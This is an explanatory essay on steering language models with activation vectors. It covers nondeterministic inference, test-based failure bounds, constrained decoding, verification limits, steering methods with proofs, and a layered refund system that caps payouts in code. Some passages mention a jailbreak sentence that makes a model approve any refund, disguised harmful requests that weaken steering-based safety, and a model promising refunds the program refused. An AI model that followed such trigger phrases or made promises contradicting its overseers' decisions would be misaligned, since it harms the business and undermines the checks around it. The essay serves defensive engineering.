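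In a passage quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata says he now thinks of neurons less as detectors of objects and more as control flow, and that a neuron's job is often to gate a region of the network. Changing such a neuron could affect that whole region, just as changing a condition in ordinary software can affect everything that runs after it. An engineer making the change would need to understand the region as well as the neuron.

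A neuron that responds to several related topics can look orderly to a researcher, but someone who edits it to change one topic may also change the others. If the shop strengthened the Titanic neuron to make its model talk more about the Titanic exhibition it sponsors, the model might also bring up steam engines and other voyages. Tigges and colleagues found a Colorado neuron that, in rare cases, also responds to tornadoes. An engineer could test dozens of ordinary conversations without seeing that second response.

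### What better tools could fix

Some of these limits come from current methods. Engineers can choose better tokens and examples, filter out unwanted differences, account for how a model rescales its activations, and vary the steering strength from token to token. If a concept lies on a known curve, they can steer along that curve. A reliable map of a model's neurons would also help them predict which other behaviours depend on the part they want to change.

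Comparing steering with prompting gives a rough idea of how much steering could improve. On SteerScope, a prompt made the smaller Gemma model express concepts much more strongly than difference of means did, with less loss of relevance. The extra loss must therefore come mostly from the steering method. The loss that remains with a prompt may be partly unavoidable, because an answer about sorting a list becomes a little less relevant if it has to mention apple trees, whichever method is used.

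Steering is also imprecise because of how models learn. Nobody assigned caution a place in the network, and training rewards correct predictions whether or not the parts that produce them are separate. Sharing parts is also useful. A vector made from conversations about refunds may work for exchanges and repairs because the model uses some of the same parts for all three. Removing every overlap between concepts would probably sacrifice some of the generalisation that makes language models useful.

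Steering can also be imprecise because the request is vague. The owner might complain that her caution vector makes replies more formal, but a cautious reply that asks for documents and cites the return policy may need to be more formal. Measuring the model's internals can't show how much of that formality she wanted. She could remove the ambiguity by defining caution as, for example, asking for a receipt whenever a refund exceeds 100 dollars, but the billing program could then enforce that rule without steering.

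## Can a steered model be repeated, tested and guaranteed like software?

Even if the billing program requests the receipts, the model still writes the replies, and the owner may want to steer them. An engineer can make a steered model give the same reply to the same input, as she would expect of ordinary software, but it will run more slowly. She can also test a new vector before customers see it, though she will learn less than she did from testing the refund rule. If she wants to rule out the worst failures completely, her strongest guarantees come from the code around the model.

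### Why the same prompt can produce different replies

Most chatbots draw each token at random, so two customers who send the same message may get replies that differ from the first word on. The engineer can prevent this by always taking the most probable token, or by fixing the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a seed controls only the sampling. Rounding can also make the probabilities vary from run to run.

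Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format,

$$(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1 = 1$$

$$10^{20} + (-10^{20} + 1) = 0$$

Near $10^{20}$, neighbouring numbers in this format are 16,384 apart. Adding 1 to $-10^{20}$ therefore changes nothing, and the two large numbers then cancel. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave a more extreme example, a program that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

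A language model adds up thousands of numbers to compute each new activation. The rounding errors are usually too small to matter, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280 of a reply. These are neighbouring values in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use. The change put a different token in first place, and the rest of the reply diverged.

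### How other customers affect a reply

Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation in a language model's output between runs isn't mainly caused by graphics processors doing many calculations at once and adding up the results in whatever order they finish, although that is a common explanation. When its researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical every time.

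The size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together, varies. To use the processor efficiently, the server may add a long list of numbers in one go when the batch is large, but split the list into parts when the batch is small. The two methods round differently, so the same message can get a different reply at three in the morning than at noon, even if the program always takes the most probable token.

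The researchers tested this by asking Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, without random sampling. They got 80 different versions of the reply. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

This difference is harmless, but Qi and colleagues also tested 188 requests that required the model to operate other software. For two of them, the model issued a different command when the batch changed. In the shop, a different command could mean that the program refunds one customer and not another.

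*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that replies can also change with the number and version of graphics processors. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning. *DiFR* (2025) describes another cause in mixture-of-experts models. The groups of neurons in these models can have limited capacity, so other customers' tokens may affect which groups process yours.

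### The price of identical replies

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. This property is called batch invariance. With the new code, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

The model ran more slowly, however. A server running Qwen3-8B normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, which is 62 per cent longer than normal. The researchers hadn't tried very hard to optimise the code, so a mature version would probably be faster.

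Two widely used inference engines, SGLang and vLLM, now offer batch invariance. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the feature for SGLang, where it builds on code from Thinking Machines Lab. According to SGLang's documentation, it works with random sampling and with several of the engine's usual methods for saving time. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* explains how to turn the feature on with a single setting and lists dozens of tested models, including both gpt-oss models and the smaller Gemma 2. vLLM still calls the feature a beta and warns that it may reduce speed.

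*LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, is designed to avoid slowing down every request. It lets the model generate tokens at full speed, then checks them with a repeatable calculation and goes back if the two disagree. The extra work is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatability, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The shop could check refund decisions this way and skip the check for questions about opening hours.

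Qi and colleagues instead keep the size and layout of the batch fixed, so the processor always handles the protected request the same way. For the same amount of work, one version of their method was 2.15 to 2.22 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The results stay identical only while the batch size, hardware and software stay the same.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes that exact repeatability is a solvable engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. The experiments support this, but the engineer should still test her own server. Qi and colleagues found that replies varied on one type of NVIDIA processor even when the model handled a single request at a time. They traced the variation to a standard routine for computing attention, and the replies stopped varying when they switched that routine off.

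Adding a fixed steering vector shouldn't make the output less repeatable, because the hook adds each number in the vector to one number in the activation, and the batch doesn't affect that. Conditional steering could, because it computes a similarity by adding up thousands of products, and a rounding difference could push a borderline case over the threshold and turn steering on. The engineer would have to make that sum batch-invariant as well.

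### Repeatable replies can still be unpredictable

A repeatable model will give the same reply if a customer sends "My kettle broke" twice. It may still respond differently to "The kettle has stopped working", because the new wording has different tokens, which produce different activations. Earlier tests found that some steering vectors stopped working after a reasonable change in wording. The engineer can check the refund rule by reading its code, but there is no line of code that covers every way of describing a broken kettle.

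If a batch-invariant model misreads a particular complaint, it will misread it every time, whereas a variable one might sometimes get it right. But a consistent mistake is easier to investigate. The engineer can run the conversation again without the steering vector and compare the two replies. If nothing else has changed, the vector caused the difference. On an ordinary server, the difference might instead come from a change in how many other requests the server was handling.

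### What a test without failures proves

Suppose that the engineer tests a new vector on 300 conversations and finds no unacceptable replies. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^{n}$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence, she sets that probability to 5 per cent:

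$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that. One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. The bound holds only if somebody recognises every failure. If an automatic judge catches only 80 per cent of them, 300 trials with no detected failures give an upper bound of about 1.25 per cent.

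Trials are independent only if each one adds new information. Running one conversation 300 times on a repeatable server counts as one trial, because the reply can't change. Three hundred versions of ten basic complaints are better, but they probably provide much less information than 300 unrelated conversations.

The test conversations must also resemble the ones the model will handle later. Suppose a certain sentence makes the model approve any refund, and one customer in 10,000 uses it. A test of 300 typical conversations has only a 3 per cent chance of including that sentence. If someone posts it online, one refund request in ten might contain it, and the old test's bound would no longer apply. The jailbreak experiments showed the same danger, since steering barely affected safety on plain harmful requests but greatly weakened it on disguised ones.

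The engineer can learn more from two tests of the refund rule, one on either side of the limit, than from thousands of tests of the model, because she can also read the rule's code.

### Enforcing a format

The program that chooses the output tokens can guarantee some things about a reply. In constrained decoding, it works out which tokens the required format allows next and gives all the others a probability of zero. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, each token in it gets the probability

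$$p_{i}' = \frac{p_{i}}{\sum_{j \in A} p_{j}}$$

The shop could require the model to write an order number, an amount in whole dollars, and one of the words "approve", "refuse" or "escalate". No steering vector or customer message could make it write a fourth option, because the program removes any token that would break this format after the model has computed its scores. A length limit could still cut the output short, so the billing program should reject anything unfinished.

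A correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. The model could approve 480 dollars for a kettle that cost 48, and the program would accept it. Restricting the format can also hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model gives a 90 per cent probability to asking for more information, 6 per cent to "approve" and 4 per cent to "refuse". If the format allows only the last two, their probabilities become 60 and 40 per cent, and the model seems to favour a refund.

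Banning words has a similar weakness. A program can stop the model from writing "refund", but the model can still write that the customer will get their money back.

Code can also block actions. If only the billing program can send money, it can block a 5,000-dollar refund no matter how many requests the model generates. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works, so the engineer can change the vector, the prompt or the whole model without having to prove the guarantee again. But the model can still output a message to the customer that the 5,000 dollars are on the way.

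### How far can anyone verify a language model?

Formal verification means proving that a system has some property for every possible input. A language model has too many possible inputs to try them all. The gpt-oss vocabulary of 201,088 tokens allows about $10^{53}$ ten-token messages, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than $10^{36}$ years. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that any verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to check every input in the worst case. It argues that practical verification needs inputs whose structure has a finite description. An order form with a few fixed fields might meet this requirement, unlike a complaint in the customer's own words.

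A verifier can use the weights to avoid trying every input. One method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can produce, layer by layer, but these ranges tend to become too wide. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges will calculate a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers, such errors can make the final range useless. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that beyond roughly 10 million parameters, verifiers either run out of time or produce bounds that are far too loose. The smaller gpt-oss model has about 2,000 times that many parameters.

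*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gets further by verifying a much narrower claim. At the scale of GPT-2, it proves one behaviour, closing quotation marks, for a declared set of inputs and a few candidate tokens. The proof covers a specially constructed component, not the mechanism that the original model learned. The paper also includes an example from outside the declared inputs for which the result fails. The proof uses exact fractions, so it doesn't cover every rounding difference on real hardware.

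Even a much faster verifier couldn't prove that a reply is suitably cautious, because the owner's request doesn't define a property that a computer can check.

### Steering methods that come with a proof

Some steering methods do have mathematical guarantees. The clearest concerns the activations. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, use the word "control" only for methods that guarantee a result, and "steering" for those that push towards one. Their method trains a probe with direction $w$ to score an activation for some property, such as toxicity. If the score falls outside a chosen range, the hook makes the smallest change that brings it back. For a lower limit $c$, this is

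$$h' = h + \frac{c - h \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w \qquad \text{if } h \cdot w < c$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the probe's direction is (2, 1) and the engineer requires a score of at least 6. The state (1, 2) scores 4, so the hook adds 0.4 times (2, 1), giving (1.8, 2.4), which scores 6. The hook doesn't change a state that already scores 6 or more. The proof guarantees that the probe's score will be at least 6, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's reply will be cautious.

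The guarantee would extend to the text only if the probe gave every possible activation the same score that the finished text would get. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that assumptions this strong rarely hold. They tested this by steering models from English to Spanish with probes trained on text from news, travel guides and books. A separate classifier then estimated the probability that each reply was in Spanish.

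| Source of the prompts | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training text | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Programming code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama and Mistral handled unfamiliar prompts well, but Gemma often wrote in the wrong language, French or Portuguese. The formula moves every activation into the allowed range by construction, so the guarantee about activations can hold even when this happens.

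Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, allow the safe region to have a curved boundary. They train a function $b(h)$ to be positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones, then limit how quickly an activation may approach the boundary:

$$\dot{b} \geq -\alpha b$$

Here $\dot{b}$ is the rate at which $b$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and each token counts as one step, the rule allows $b$ to fall from 2 to 1, then to 0.5, and so on without reaching zero. Control engineers use such rules to keep robots away from obstacles. They can measure where an obstacle is, but Tran and colleagues have to learn the boundary from examples of safe and unsafe replies. Each label covers a whole reply, so even the harmless opening words of a dangerous answer count as unsafe.

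The method substantially reduced successful attacks in tests with four model families and ten kinds of attack. Its guarantee holds only if the learned function captures the intended idea of safety and the activations change smoothly enough from one token to the next for the formula to apply.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) aims for a different guarantee, that steering towards refusal doesn't affect responses to harmless requests. It multiplies the activation by a learned table of numbers to get the steering vector, and restricts the table so that activations from harmless prompts should give a vector of zero. As with AlphaEdit, the restriction is based on a sample, so a harmless request that doesn't resemble the sampled prompts could still trigger some steering.

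*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also claims robustness guarantees. It treats the sequence of layers as a system to regulate, much as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature. Its guarantees therefore depend on how well that description fits the model.

Another approach is to limit how often a method makes a certain mistake. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) intervenes in the choice of tokens and uses a procedure called conformal risk control to limit unnecessary interventions. Suppose the shop has 999 conversations with known outcomes and wants at most 1 per cent of future conversations to have an unnecessary intervention. The engineer chooses a threshold that causes unnecessary interventions in no more than nine of the 999. As a precaution, the procedure counts one extra conversation with an unnecessary intervention, which makes at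 most 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent.

This bound doesn't require any theory of how the model works. However, as *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) explains for a related method, the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If customers change their behaviour once the new system starts, the cases are no longer exchangeable. Limiting unnecessary interventions also doesn't limit how many bad replies the method misses.

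### Releasing a vector and taking it back

A steering vector belongs to one version of one model. A vector for gpt-oss-120b has 2,880 numbers, so trying to add it to a model that uses 4,096 numbers per token would cause an error the engineer would notice at once. If a new version had activations of the same length, the hook would run normally even if the old direction no longer had much to do with caution, and she could easily miss the problem. A light round of fine-tuning might leave the vector usable, but she would have to test it to find out.

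She should therefore treat the model and its steering settings as a single release. Each release record should identify the exact weights, the vector, the layer, the token positions, the strength and any conditions for steering. It should also include the prompt, the template that marks who is speaking, the sampling settings, the inference engine and the type of processor. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can confirm that nobody has replaced the weights or the vector under the same name.

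Before each release, she can run a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. For exact rules, such as the format of a refund request, a single failure should block the release. For tone or caution, she has to compare failure rates, which can be imprecise when the sample is small. If 5 per cent of replies fail in a test of 300 conversations, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.

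Running the old and new versions on the same conversations makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose 12 replies get worse, four get better and the rest stay about the same. If the update made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. That is reason to test more conversations and to read the 12 replies that got worse. She should also keep some conversations out of the set she uses to adjust the vector, because otherwise she may only be fitting the vector to the test.

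A useful log records the customer's message, the release, the random seed, whether steering was active, the model's reply and what the billing program did. With a repeatable server, this is enough to rerun a disputed conversation with and without the vector. The shop can then tell whether the vector changed the reply, but not which concept inside the model was responsible. The log will also contain personal details, so the shop needs to restrict access and delete old entries.

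Removing a vector is easier than undoing an edit to the weights, because the hook never changed the stored model. The engineer can release a new vector to 1 per cent of customers first and switch it off if complaints rise. But conversations already under way still contain steered replies, which continue to influence later replies. The inference engine may also have saved intermediate results from the steered model to avoid repeating work, so she must clear these or keep a separate set for each vector. Switching off the hook also doesn't reverse any refunds the shop has already paid.

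### A refund system in layers

The shop can combine these methods so that a bad steering vector affects how the model sounds but not how much money leaves the business. The process starts with the unsteered model, which reads the complaint and fills in a form with the order number, the amount requested and the reason. Constrained decoding enforces the format. The billing program then checks that the order belongs to this customer, looks up the price, and rejects any amount greater than the customer paid. Finally, it applies the rules:

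```
total = already_refunded(order) + amount
if total > 500: decision = "refuse"
elif amount > 100 and not receipt_on_file(order): decision = "ask for receipt"
else: decision = "approve"
```

The first line adds earlier refunds for the same order, so a customer can't get around the limit by asking for two payments of 400 dollars. The program must also check the total and record the payment as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests for 300 dollars that arrived together could both pass before the program had recorded either. The receipt must come from the shop's records, because if the model judged whether a photograph showed a valid receipt, this rule would be only as reliable as the model.

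After deciding, the program writes the sentence stating the decision and the amount. The model writes the rest of the reply, and the hook adds a vector only during this part, perhaps to make the tone warmer after a refusal. Another check looks for any amount in the model's text that differs from the decision. If it finds one, the customer gets a standard reply instead. This check would catch a wrong amount such as "800 dollars" but not "we'll make sure you get everything back", so the shop also needs a probe or a member of staff to look for promises that don't state an amount.

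| Possible failure | Protection | Is it a guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop pays more than 500 dollars on one order | Limit in the billing program | Yes, if every payment goes through the program |
| The decision sentence gives the wrong amount | The program copies the amount from its own record | Yes, if the record is right |
| The model misunderstands the complaint | Tests, and confirmation by the customer | No |
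| The model promises something the program refused | Check on amounts, probe and staff | No |
| The tone is cold or too apologetic | Steering and tests | No |

The model can still make expensive mistakes within the limit. If it gets 1 per cent of 10,000 complaints wrong and the program approves a refund each time, the shop could lose up to 50,000 dollars. The code limits each payment, so the owner can work out this maximum, and she can lower it by reducing the limit or having staff check large refunds.

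The design also makes the vector easier to test. The engineer has to check whether it improves the tone without leading the model to make promises or contradict the decision, but she doesn't have to search for phrases that would make the model pay out 5,000 dollars. If the new tone annoys customers, she can remove the vector the same day without changing the billing program's rules.
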